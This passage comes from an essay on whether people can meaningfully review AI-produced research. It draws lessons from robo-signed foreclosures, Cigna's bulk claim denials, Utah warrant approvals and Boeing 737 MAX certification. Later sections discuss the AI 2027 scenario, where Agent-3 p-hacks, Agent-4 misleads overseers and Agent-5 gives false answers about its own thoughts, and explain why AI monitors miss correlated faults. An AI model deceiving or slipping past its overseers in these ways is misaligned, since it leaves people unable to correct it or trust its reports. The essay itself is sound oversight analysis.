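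Under any reasonable assumptions, people could not read everything. They also could not check most of the finished work, at least if checking takes anything like three days per copy. Even if checking were a hundred times quicker, they would cover only one thirtieth of the work. Hiring would not solve the problem, because checking everything would take 600,000 qualified people.

People might still be able to examine the most important decisions properly. If checking a change to the next model took one person 20 days, the silo's researchers could together check ten such changes a day. They would have to trust many of the smaller results behind each change without checking them, which would make the review weaker but still meaningful.

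It also does not follow that anyone will rubber-stamp the rest. The estimates show only how much work people would leave unchecked. A company could hold that work back until someone reviews it, let the AIs act on it without human approval, or require a signature and get one from somebody who has not read it. Volume does not force the company to choose the third option.

### What AI researchers expect

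Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, 11 of them current or former staff of leading AI companies. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers asked participants whether they had read *AI 2027* but had no planned question about review capacity, which came up only in passing. They invited 182 people, who were not chosen at random, and one author identified the themes, so the counts are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe.

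In 17 of the interviews, participants worried that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Field and colleagues call this adaptation lag, and it covers slow regulators and institutions as well as overstretched reviewers. Two participants thought validation was the hard part of coming up with research ideas, because AI systems can easily generate many ideas but have trouble telling good ones from bad. That fits the view that checking becomes the scarce resource, although these two were talking about what AI systems find difficult. One scientist at a leading company was more concerned about understanding than about time, and imagined an AI whose methods people could not grasp even if it tried its best to explain them, much as a ten-year-old could not understand how a language model works.

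Most of Field and colleagues' participants expected AI to speed up research at first, with human oversight still limiting the pace, and later to run whole research cycles on its own. At that later stage, one professor said, "the human will become the bottleneck, the companies will try to remove the humans". A scientist at a leading company similarly predicted that human time will stop holding back progress once models can evaluate their own answers well enough. Both expected companies to stop depending on staff, in which case nobody might ask for staff approval at all. Neither described staff approving work they had not read.

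## Approval without reading in human organisations

People approve things they have not read even when there is little to read. A reviewer may skip the reading because her employer's quota leaves no time for it, because a deadline is close, or because she faces no consequences for approving something wrong. If these causes matter as much as volume, a company could have enough reviewers and they could still approve work without reading it. Three American cases have unusually good evidence of how long the signers took: bank employees who signed foreclosure papers, doctors at the insurer Cigna who rejected claims, and Utah judges who approved search warrants.

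### Foreclosure affidavits

When a mortgage servicer, the company that collects the payments, forecloses on a house through the courts, it files a sworn affidavit. The affidavit states what the borrower owes, including fees and penalties, and the person who signs it swears to know the facts personally. Servicers' staff prepared these documents with help from law firms and other contractors. Foreclosures had been rising since 2007, and about 2.4 million mortgages were in foreclosure at the end of 2010.

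Robo-signing came to light in depositions, when lawyers questioned foreclosure processors under oath. According to the Congressional Research Service's *"Robo-Signing" and Other Alleged Documentation Problems in Judicial and Nonjudicial Foreclosure Processes*, the depositions led many to doubt that the signers knew what they had sworn to. Several large mortgage servicers paused foreclosure sales while they reviewed their procedures. In October 2010 the Office of Inspector General at HUD, the federal housing department, began the investigation it reported in *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), which covers five large servicers.

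The Wall Street Journal (2012) reported that investigators found an employee at Ally who routinely signed 400 affidavits a day, or 10,000 a month, without looking at the supporting documents. Ally said that it regretted "possible procedural deficiencies" and that senior management had acted quickly on learning of them. At Wells Fargo, employees testified that they signed up to 600 documents a day without trying to verify them, according to HuffPost. Over an eight-hour day, 400 signatures would allow 72 seconds per document, and 600 would allow 48 seconds. Mortgage News Daily's *OIG Audit* describes a Bank of America manager who signed for only an hour and a half to two hours a day. She read the first paragraph of a document, then looked for the place to sign.

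Wells Fargo's employees told their managers that they "could not handle" the workload. According to National Mortgage News' *HUD Audits Detail 'Robo' Behavior on FHA Loans*, the bank then cut the time allowed for returning a document from between five and seven days to between 24 and 48 hours. It also hired a former pizza restaurant worker, a department store cashier and a factory worker to process foreclosure documents at one office. In performance reviews, Bank of America held employees to as many as 50 documents an hour, or 72 seconds each. Citigroup had no way to track how many documents its employees signed. The Federal Reserve testified to the House Financial Services Committee in July 2011 that mortgage servicers had stressed timeliness instead of quality and adequate monitoring of workloads.

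A rough calculation suggests that the banks could have checked the documents properly. If each of the 2.4 million foreclosures needed three sworn documents, and checking one against the loan records took an hour, the job would have taken 7.2 million hours, or a year's work for about 3,600 people nationwide. The work required care and some training, and the banks could have recruited for it within months. They had too few reviewers because they had not hired them, whereas OpenBrain would need some 600,000 experts to check each copy's daily work.

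In the last quarter of 2010, the Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS examined 14 mortgage servicers that together handled more than two-thirds of the market. Their *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011) reported that people signing foreclosure documents often had not checked them or did not know enough to swear to them. This finding was based mainly on staff interviews and the servicers' self-assessments. The regulators also read about 2,800 files, in which the borrowers were seriously behind on their payments and the servicers generally held the papers that entitled them to foreclose. Fees were sometimes wrong, but the servicers undercharged as often as they overcharged. In a limited number of cases the foreclosure should not have gone ahead, for instance because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was keeping up payments under a trial loan modification. The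 sample was too small to estimate reliably how many such cases there were nationally.

Most of what the employees swore to was therefore probably true, so checking must have seemed pointless to them. But the affidavits were supposed to protect borrowers in the cases where the statements were false, and signing without checking gave those borrowers no protection. The employees were also unlikely to learn of these errors later, since the regulators found weak quality control and internal auditing at all 14 servicers.

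The penalties came late and fell mainly on the companies. Wells Fargo's managers had been pressing staff about the 48-hour deadline in March 2008, but the regulators did not issue orders against the 14 servicers and two of their contractors until April 2011. The servicers had to hire independent firms to review foreclosures from 2009 and 2010, according to *Correcting Foreclosure Practices* (2012) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In June 2011 the OCC also told national banks to assess their own foreclosure management by the end of September, and gave guidance on staffing and on handling affidavits. Several large banks agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the Justice Department early in 2012, according to Common Dreams (2012).

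### Bulk denials at Cigna

Many American states require a health insurer to have one of its doctors review a claim before rejecting it on medical grounds. The doctor signs the rejection to certify that she has judged the treatment medically unnecessary. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had signed more than 300,000 rejections in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

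At Cigna, software did the claim review that a doctor's signature was supposed to certify. The company kept a list, known internally as PXDX, of the tests and procedures it would accept for each diagnosis. If a claim did not match the list, the system marked it for denial, and a doctor signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. A former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds "to do 50 at a time".

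ProPublica learned from internal documents and former employees that doctors at the health insurer Cigna were rejecting claims without opening patients' files. One patient, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, had grown suspicious after Cigna refused to pay for his $350 blood test for a vitamin D deficiency. The medical director who signed his denial letter had rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022.

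At 1.2 seconds a claim, those 121,000 rejections would have taken her about 40 hours, or one working week in two months. All 300,000 would have taken 100 hours. The company had set aside almost no time for reading the files. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000 hours, enough to occupy about 150 doctors for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the design of the system, told ProPublica that reviewing every rejection by hand would mean hiring many more medical directors, and that this was "not efficient".

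Cigna could also deal with the volume by paying small claims without looking at them. This had been cheaper than denying them in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, which could cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as the treatments on the list typically cost. In 2014 the company was paying claims for a nerve damage test without review. It estimated that adding the test to the list would let it reject more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or $135 a claim. That was too little to justify paying a doctor to study each file, but signing denials in bulk cost almost nothing, and Cigna added the test.

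The doctors had little reason to resist. Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had handled. It expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so few denials would come back for review. According to a former executive, the legal department had approved the idea even though the people who devised it thought it might fall into a grey area.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it had built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but it declined to elaborate. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment and so did not deny anyone care. That is fair, although patients could still receive an unexpected bill. The claim about speeding up payment fits poorly with the nerve test, which Cigna had already been paying for every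 time. But ProPublica's evidence does not establish how many claims Cigna paid through the system.

The article prompted officials to criticise the system, but it reported little or no change in practice. Maryland's insurance regulator said that the system as described raised "some red flags", and a former California insurance commissioner thought it warranted an investigation. Van Terheyden got his money after seven months and two appeals.

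### Search warrants in Utah

The US Constitution generally requires police to get a warrant from a neutral judge before they search a home. An officer writes an affidavit, and by signing the warrant, the judge certifies that the facts in the affidavit amount to probable cause, roughly a reasonable basis for expecting the search to find evidence of a crime. The suspect knows nothing about the application, so nobody argues the other side.

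Police in Utah apply for search warrants online, through a system that records, to the second, when a judge opens an affidavit and when she decides. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported that one judge approved a search of a massage parlour 26 seconds after opening the nine-page affidavit. Court officials suggested that in cases like this the judge might have already read and rejected an earlier version, or the officer might have sent several applications that relied on the same facts.

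*Unwarranted Warrants?* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) examined 33,465 warrant applications from March 2017 to January 2020. Judges approved 93 per cent at the first attempt and 98 per cent in the end. Half of the reviews took about three minutes or less, and a tenth of the approvals took under a minute. The paper tested whether certain kinds of application explained this speed. Excluding warrants for drink-driving blood tests, which are short and urgent, raised the median approval time by only 21 seconds, from 2 minutes 50 seconds. Excluding affidavits that closely resembled others lowered the median slightly, and excluding resubmissions made little difference.

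De Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed or did not finish at least half of the affidavits they approved. How serious this is depends on how much of an affidavit a judge needs to read. The median affidavit has 979 words, which would take an average adult just over four minutes to read. Only about half of an affidavit is facts about the case, and the rest is mostly standard wording and the officer's qualifications. The median factual text is 465 words, or about two minutes' reading. A typical judge could have read the facts of a typical affidavit, but would have had less than a minute left to think about them and issue the warrant.

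More worryingly, judges spent hardly any longer on long affidavits than on short ones. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, where zero means no relation, and it was no higher when de Figueiredo and colleagues counted only the factual text. Judges who took breaks after opening a file could weaken this correlation considerably, and at least one approval took nearly two days by the clock. Length does become a statistically significant predictor of review time once the analysis controls for other factors. Some individual approvals are much harder to excuse. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a night-time, no-knock search based on nearly 2,700 words of dense facts, which would mean reading about 3,500 words a minute. Another spent 39 seconds approving a warrant that identified its target only as a rose gold iPhone with a clear case and a broken screen protector. The warrant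 could have covered any phone of that description, though the mistake was probably harmless in practice.

The Utah courts dispute the study. In a statement to KSL NewsRadio, reported in *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), they said that they had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the researchers had not corrected them. The courts' own data gave an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. This conflicts less with the study than it seems to, because three minutes is the study's median and its mean is about nine minutes, even without the 17 longest reviews. If most judges take three minutes and a few leave a file open for an hour or more, the average could well be 12 minutes, which makes it a poor guide to the time spent on a typical warrant.

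Warrants alone were not an impossible load for Utah's judges. In 2019 the state's police submitted about 37 applications a day. Utah has eight judicial districts, each typically with one judge on call, so each of those judges received between four and five applications a day on average. At 15 minutes each, they would take a little over an hour. Judges in busy districts had more, and a judge on call also handled arrest warrants, protective orders and bail, sometimes late at night. Quick reviews also long predate Utah's electronic system. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study that observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of 2 minutes 12 seconds.

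Judges also differed widely within some districts, where one judge was 15 or 20 percentage points more likely to approve a warrant than a colleague, or took seven times as long. These judges took turns at the same duty, so workload probably explains little of the difference. Former prosecutors spent about two minutes longer than other judges and approved fewer applications. De Figueiredo and colleagues had expected the opposite, and suggest that experience with warrants may have taught these judges what to look for. They also argue that not all the judges were rubber stamps, since some refused applications.

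A judge who approves a bad warrant will probably never find out. She has legal immunity, and the courts have no routine way of telling her whether the search found anything. Defendants can ask the trial court to exclude the evidence, but in a study of 7,500 criminal cases that de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, they did so in fewer than 5 per cent of cases and succeeded in 0.69 per cent of all cases. Refusing an application is more trouble for the judge. Refusals took a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds, more than twice as long as approvals, and she is asked to give a reason. She may also have to deal with the disappointed officer again that week.

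Critics have proposed changes, some aimed at this imbalance. The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that some groups wanted a law requiring judges to explain in writing why they had approved a warrant. De Figueiredo and colleagues suggest random audits of judges' decisions. They doubt that a compulsory minimum review time would help, since a judge could wait it out without reading. When the study was discussed at de Figueiredo's law school in February 2026, UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* (2026) still presented reform as necessary.

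### Deadlines, workloads and mistakes

None of these cases shows what the same reviewers would have done with a lighter load or a later deadline. Bert Huang's study of federal judges, cited by De Figueiredo and colleagues, comes closer. After the attacks of September 2001, new deportation policies sent an unexpected wave of immigration cases to certain appeals courts. Huang found signs that these courts then identified fewer problems in trial judges' rulings in civil cases, which had nothing to do with immigration. Since there was no obvious reason for the civil cases to have changed, the extra work is the most likely explanation.

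This is good evidence that volume weakens review, because it affected even professional judges with no quota to meet. It doesn't quite show that they missed more errors that mattered, since they may instead have become more tolerant of small ones. They also kept finding problems, so the extra volume reduced their scrutiny but didn't end it.

Deadlines seem to have a separate effect. Federal trial courts use the "six-month list" to push judges to decide sooner. De Figueiredo and others found that judges who faced this deadline decided faster and appeared to make more mistakes. Jonathan Petkun later studied the same list and also found faster decisions, but his evidence on mistakes was mixed. Mistakes are hard to attribute to the deadline because the cases still open near it may be the hard ones, in which any judge would make more mistakes. It seems safe to say that deadlines make reviewers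 faster, but only plausible that they also lead to more mistakes.

More time would not have caught every error. Van Terheyden's first appeal went to a second Cigna doctor, who considered his case individually and still upheld the refusal. Cigna wrote that his records contained no earlier diagnosis of vitamin D deficiency, which was what the test was meant to find out. An outside doctor reversed the decision. The second review failed through poor judgement, or perhaps through loyalty to the company's rules, and the same doctor might well have reached the same decision with more time.

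Careful reading cannot reveal a false statement that is consistent with the rest of a document. De Figueiredo and colleagues begin with the case of Breonna Taylor, whom Louisville police shot dead in her home in 2020 during a raid for which they had a warrant. Officers had lied in the application. According to press reports they cite, the judge signed five such warrants within 12 minutes. A slower reader might have noticed how little evidence there was that Taylor was dangerous, and De Figueiredo and colleagues think the judge should have. But to catch the lie, the judge would have had to question the officer or check with somebody else. Similarly, finding a wrong balance in the foreclosure affidavits required checking the loan records. Reading alone would also not reveal the problem with the report on a new mix of training data, which was accurate in every line but misleading because of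 what it left out.

### Which causes OpenBrain's staff share

Incentives best explain the Cigna case. The doctors had hours to spare, but the company saved money because they did not use that time. Volume and incentives both contributed to the foreclosure case. The number of foreclosures rose, and managers responded with quotas and shorter deadlines when they could have added staff. The Utah judges had no quota to meet or profit to protect, but they had urgent requests, many other duties, and almost no chance of hearing about a wrong approval. That last condition probably matters most because it held in quiet districts as well as busy ones. Volume alone does not easily explain the Cigna case or the judges who took seven times as long as their colleagues.

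OpenBrain's staff in AI 2027 have far more to review than any of these people, but they have no quota. They work in shifts around the clock because they want to keep up, and the safety team keeps looking for problems after the Oversight Committee has voted. The bank clerks, by contrast, had no reason to care whether an affidavit was right. OpenBrain's leadership is more like the managers at Wells Fargo. It hears that the reviewers cannot cope, but it keeps to the schedule because a rival is two months behind.

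OpenBrain's staff share the judges' lack of feedback. In the race ending, approving something wrong does kill them, but this happens years later and to everyone, including careful reviewers, so it gives no individual a reason to spend another hour on a particular result. In the meantime most approvals appear to turn out well, and the staff's trust in Agent-3's advice grows, much as a bank employee might have come to trust affidavits that were nearly always true.

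OpenBrain has also made it easier to approve than to object. After Agent-3 passes its honesty tests, anyone who objects has to prove that something is wrong. Utah judges likewise have to give a reason for refusing a warrant but can reuse the officer's wording when they approve one. The comparison makes OpenBrain look somewhat better than it should, because most warrant applications probably do meet the standard, and nobody at the company can say the same about Agent-4's research.

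However, in all three human cases the law required a named person's signature. The bank, the insurer or the police could not proceed without it, so they obtained signatures that certified little. AI 2027 describes no such rule for OpenBrain's experiments during 2027, and a company that needs no signature can let the research run without asking anyone to pretend to have read it. The human cases are a better guide to the parts of the scenario that do require permission, such as Agent-5's high-level decisions in 2028 and the changes in the slowdown ending that every committee member has to sign.

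## Overseers who depend on the account of those they oversee

The bank employees who signed foreclosure affidavits could have opened the loan records, and Cigna's doctors the patients' files. Other reviewers read everything they receive, but can still approve something dangerous because the party under review selected and wrote the material. Something similar happened when American officials certified the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice in less than five months, killing 346 people.

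The first aircraft crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and the second in Ethiopia in March 2019. Each time, a faulty sensor misreported the angle at which the wings met the air, which triggered MCAS, flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the model as safe in March 2017 and grounded it three days after the second crash. In its review, FAA (2022) identified MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and its power over the aircraft's trim as safety issues.

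The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, which criticises Boeing and the FAA more harshly than the Transportation Department's inspector general, who audits the FAA, does. But the inspector general also found that the FAA had significantly misunderstood MCAS.

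### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to qualified people outside the agency, including a manufacturer's own staff. When it certified the Boeing 737 MAX, the FAA called these people authorised representatives. Boeing paid them, but they acted for the FAA when they checked whether a design met the rules. The agency has relied on delegation for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries also delegate, because a manufacturer's engineers know its products best.

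The representatives inspect and test the aircraft, and the FAA then reviews part of their work, concentrating on what seems riskiest. The current programme, which dates from 2005, was meant to leave well-understood, low-risk designs to the representatives so that the FAA could examine new or safety-critical ones itself. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 per cent of the certification activities for their own aircraft, so Boeing's share on the MAX was not unusually high.

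Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 47 staff, including 25 engineers and technical project managers. They oversaw a Boeing organisation of 1,500 people who did most of the certification work on the agency's behalf. That is about 32 people for each member of the FAA office, a heavy load, but much lighter than the one OpenBrain's researchers face.

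Delegation had coincided with a remarkable safety record. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines flew more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death. The record also reflects good pilots, maintenance and older designs, so it doesn't show how much the delegated reviews contributed. But it explains why few people at the FAA would have felt an urgent need to check Boeing's account of a system the company presented as a small change.

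### How Boeing described MCAS

The MAX updated an aircraft that the FAA had first certified in 1967, and the agency relied on Boeing to say which changes were significant. According to the inspector general's final report, Boeing did not identify MCAS as significant, so the FAA did not focus on it. Boeing employees had discussed how to describe the system several years earlier.

According to a May 2013 entry in Boeing's compliance database, every new "buzzword" cost the company and the airlines money through changes to manuals and training. The entry recommended looking into dropping the name MCAS and treating the software as part of Speed Trim, a system that older 737s already had. Under the resulting plan, recorded in a June email, employees would keep the name internally, but "externally we would communicate it as an addition to Speed Trim". The email warned that emphasising a new function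 might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative, whose job was to look after the FAA's interests, agreed to the plan.

Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines required a discount of at least $1 million on every MAX if the FAA made pilots of the previous model train in a simulator. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so a simulator requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and almost $400 million.

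Boeing replied in September 2020 that the team had recommended keeping the name MCAS and that its manager had agreed. The reply was accurate but left out what they had decided to tell people outside the company. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concedes that no senior officials attended the meeting, that the description was technically accurate, and that some of the documents Boeing gave the FAA did call MCAS new. The FAA therefore had the information, but Boeing had also told it that the change was minor.

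In November 2012, a Boeing test pilot in the company's simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated without cause, and found the outcome "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA assumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and Boeing said it had not been required to.

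The same internal record gave a typical reaction time of about four seconds, which matched the guidance, so an engineer could have left out the ten-second case as an outlier in good faith. But that case was what a reviewer most needed to know about, because airlines would fly the aircraft thousands of times with pilots of varying ability, and some would react slowly. The safety assessment Boeing submitted also left out key assumptions about how pilots would react, so nothing in it would have prompted its readers to ask about slow reactions.

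### The redesign in March 2016

Boeing designed MCAS for extreme manoeuvres. During flight tests, engineers found that they also needed it at lower speeds, so they gave it more power to move the horizontal stabiliser, the surface on the tail that tilts the aircraft up or down. On 30 March 2016, the MAX programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, approved the change. Boeing did not then reassess the system or analyse what would happen if parts of it failed.

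About three hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, emailed an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual and the training material. The official agreed without knowing about the redesign, and pilots flew the aircraft without knowing MCAS existed. The timing looks suspicious, but the committee could not determine whether Forkner knew about the redesign when he sent the email.

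The FAA's own pilots were test-flying the MAX that summer and knew about the change, and Boeing mentioned it in briefings to various FAA staff, though it played down its importance. But Courthouse News reported that the certification engineers and the officials who set training requirements told the inspector general they had been unaware of it. According to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), Boeing had not submitted certification documents on the modifications, including the large increase in the system's ability to lower the nose. The engineers and training officials could have learned of the changes from colleagues, but they had no reason to ask.

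Inside Boeing, Teal also approved the redesign on the basis of what others told him. He told the committee's staff that when he signed it off, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly or that a test pilot had found the slow reaction catastrophic. He said he had relied on the advice of the programme's engineers. As chief engineer, he could have asked them anything, and he had far more access than the FAA.

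Some engineers asked the right questions. In December 2015, an authorised representative asked whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. In June 2016, another Boeing employee involved in the delegated work asked what would happen if the sensor readings were faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. The answer was wrong, though it may well have been an honest mistake. The same month, an engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it wasn't, except that a pilot could fight the system and gradually lose the aircraft's trim, which is roughly what happened in both crashes. The committee found that a representative's concerns from this period never reached the FAA.

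The representatives were also under pressure. In a Boeing survey of November 2016, 39 per cent of respondents said they had experienced "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The inspector general cited cases in which managers pushed for a finding of compliance without allowing enough time to review the design. According to ARY News' *Boeing kept authorities in the dark on key 737 MAX design changes*, the inspector general had said in an earlier report that all the formally reported cases had been "satisfactorily addressed", but this is only mildly reassuring because many of those under pressure were afraid to report it.

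A representative could fail to speak up even when the facts were clear. In August 2017, Boeing discovered that a light that warns pilots when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagree did not work on more than 80 per cent of the fleet. A representative agreed to postpone the repair until 2020, and nobody told the FAA or the airlines until after the first crash. The FAA later said that safety rules had not required the light, but that Boeing had to make it work because it was part of the approved design.

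### Would a more careful reader have caught it?

In January 2019, after the first crash, FAA engineers began asking detailed questions about MCAS at meetings with Boeing. According to Gates, they then wrote a report concluding that Boeing's submissions were too unclear and incomplete for an outside reader of the safety assessment to fully understand what MCAS did. FAA managers were still reviewing the report when the second aircraft crashed. They never finished it, because they considered it "overtaken by events".

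This finding suggests that more time to read the safety assessment would not have been enough, though more time to ask questions might have been. The agency's staff could have asked for Boeing's records of pilot reaction times, or for an analysis of what a failed sensor would do, and they would probably have received them. But they first had to suspect that MCAS mattered, and Boeing's description gave them little reason to. With only 25 engineers and project managers, they did not have time to question every system that Boeing called minor, which made them more dependent on its account.

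Some of the FAA's failures had causes other than missing information. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes cases in which the agency's managers overruled its technical experts and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on another aircraft, the 787. In a draft survey of the FAA's aviation safety staff in 2020, 49 per cent of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns. Better information would have helped little if managers were going to set it aside.

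Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The Department of Transportation's inspector general agreed in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* that they had followed the established process, and blamed limitations in the process itself. Senior House Republicans took a similar view in AJOT's *Ranking Members Graves, Graves Statement on the DOT Inspector General's Boeing 737* and called for re-examining the assumptions behind the decisions. The Transportation Department said that poor communication between Boeing and the FAA had hampered the work. Boeing told reporters that it was "committed to transparency with the FAA", according to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Withheld Facts on Flight-Control System Blamed for 2 Fatal Crashes* (2020). Its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, testified that the company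 had left MCAS out of the manuals to avoid giving pilots more detail than they could use.

These replies are a reasonable defence against the charge of breaking rules, but they do little to show that the review was sound. If two organisations can follow every step and still certify an aircraft whose key software the regulator does not understand, completing the steps is weak evidence that the aircraft is safe.

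The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to strengthen its oversight. The inspector general's 14 recommendations of February 2021 overlap with the law. They include new procedures for manufacturers to tell the FAA about changes to their safety assessments, and an examination of the conflict of interest when engineers both finalise a design and assess it for the agency. The FAA accepted all 14, though it expected some to take almost five years. It also set up an office to protect representatives from undue pressure. The Department of Transportation OIG lists two as still open. One concerns the rule for updated versions of existing aircraft, and the other would require formal records of approvals from the FAA group that let Boeing take MCAS out of the manual.

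The FAA seems to have still depended on Boeing when it retested the MAX after the crashes. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how quickly pilots react to an MCAS failure. The original review had gone wrong on this same question, and by the time of the retests everyone involved knew it mattered.

### Boards of directors

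*AI 2027* compares OpenBrain's staff to a company's board. A board depends on the people it oversees even more openly than the FAA did. Management usually writes the papers that directors read before a meeting and decides which problems are serious enough to include. Most directors have other jobs and could not redo the work themselves.

A board that approves everything may still be doing its job. Chief executives talk to directors before a vote and can drop a proposal that is likely to fail, so disagreements may never appear in the minutes. The same could be true of the officials who almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations in 2028. A system that predicts people well would have little reason to recommend something they would refuse. The number of refusals is therefore a poor measure of how much power a board or those officials have.

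A board is also meant to judge managers and strategy, not to check the engineering. A director can do this fairly well without reading code. She can compare last year's promises with this year's sales, question the outside auditors, and vote to replace the chief executive if the answers are bad. All of these work best when she has information that the chief executive does not control.

OpenBrain's leaders could judge Agent-4 by its results in the same way, and it would do very well, because its research is fast and its improvements work. These results show that it is capable, but the Oversight Committee needs to know whether it is loyal, and a disloyal system would have every reason to produce good research until it acted. A chief executive who is secretly planning to rob the company also looks good until the money disappears. But the company can usually survive the theft and hire someone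 else, while OpenBrain might not be able to recover from a betrayal by Agent-4.

### Trusting a monitor that is usually right

Reviewers who depend on a machine's account can also show automation bias, which is trusting the machine despite contrary evidence. They may become complacent and check it less carefully because it has usually been right. Automation bias does not explain the MAX case, because the FAA official who let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual had no contrary evidence to ignore.

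Complacency is hard to avoid because it often begins as a sensible use of time. Suppose AI agents produce 1,000 research reports, of which 20 have serious faults. An AI monitor flags 18 of the 20 and raises no false alarms, leaving 982 reports, two of them faulty. If a careful check takes an hour, a reviewer would need 982 hours to check them all. If she checks 50 at random instead, she has about a 90 per cent chance of finding nothing wrong. After a few weeks of finding nothing, she and her manager will probably agree that she can check fewer.

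The two remaining faults are the ones the monitor could not detect, so they are not a random selection. The monitor perhaps missed them because it came from the same kind of training as the agents and shares their blind spots. The reviewer can infer from her clean samples that such faults are rare, but not how much damage they could do. If one of them is a flaw in the training of the next model, it could do serious damage despite the 980 good reports.

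Reviewers also rely on how clearly a report is written. A confused report from a colleague often means that the work behind it is confused too, so an experienced reviewer slows down. AI-written reports remove this clue, because an AI system can write as clearly about a bad experiment as about a good one.

OpenBrain's leaders may show some automation bias in the race ending, when they take the disappearance of the warning signs more seriously than their own researchers' memos. But DeepCent is close behind, so the leaders also want to believe the problem is solved. A reassuring report from a human might have convinced them just as easily.

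### Honest authors and deceptive ones

An AI system that misjudged which details were important could mislead its readers without intending to, as Boeing's engineers may have done. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not tell whether Boeing's omissions were deliberate or bad judgement, but the FAA would have misunderstood MCAS either way. Agent-3, which has a habit of p-hacking, is in a similar position to Boeing in mid-2027, because people see mostly what it and the monitors pass on.

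OpenBrain is better placed than the FAA in one respect. The facts about MCAS were scattered among test pilots, engineers and training officials who did not share what they knew. An AI monitor that reads everything could notice that one team had redesigned a system while another was approving a manual based on the old design, even if the monitor were no cleverer than the people it replaced.

The comparison is weaker for Agent-4 and Agent-5, which intend to mislead. A reviewer who depends on an honest but selective author can learn more by asking better questions. Had the FAA asked for the slowest reaction time Boeing recorded, it would probably have learned about the ten seconds, because the figure was in the company's files and no one is known to have falsified it. Agent-4 answers such questions with needless complications, and Agent-5 supplies a tool that gives false answers about its own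 thoughts. With these AIs, a better question helps only if the reviewer can check the answer against something the AIs did not prepare.

Boeing's employees also disagreed with one another. Several raised concerns in writing, and whistleblowers later gave information to Congress. Investigators could reconstruct what had happened because the engineers had argued about it in emails that the investigators could read. OpenBrain has a similar witness when Agent-3 reports on Agent-4, and a similar record in the slowdown ending, when the copies have to write to each other in English. In the race ending, Agent-5 works for Agent-4 and both think in neuralese, so the company has no inside witness and no record it can read.

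## The case for letting AI systems do the checking

A company may not need people to read everything its AI agents produce, because checking work is often easier than producing it. Someone looking for two whole numbers that multiply to 8,633 might try 23 prime numbers before reaching 89, but anyone can confirm the answer in a minute by multiplying 89 by 97. This check works regardless of how the author found the numbers or whether they are honest.

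Parts of AI research work this way too. Once somebody writes a program that searches the training data for test questions, OpenBrain can run it on every report of a higher score and hold back any result that fails. Another program could count the experiments in the logs to catch p-hacking. A person has to think of each check once, and after that running it takes only computing time. To look for faults that nobody has anticipated, the company can add AI monitors as it adds agents, so its review capacity no longer depends on how fast it can train experts.

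On this view, people should choose the tests and investigate any warnings, and leave most of the reading to machines. In 2026 a software engineer and many mathematicians saw how well this works when they had more material than they could read.

### One engineer and a million lines of code

Bun, a program for running software written in JavaScript, has more than 22 million downloads a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Jarred Sumner (2026) describes using an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. The work took 11 days in May, with about 64 copies of the model running at the peak and Sumner supervising. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he had reasons to present the project favourably, though he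 also describes much that went wrong.

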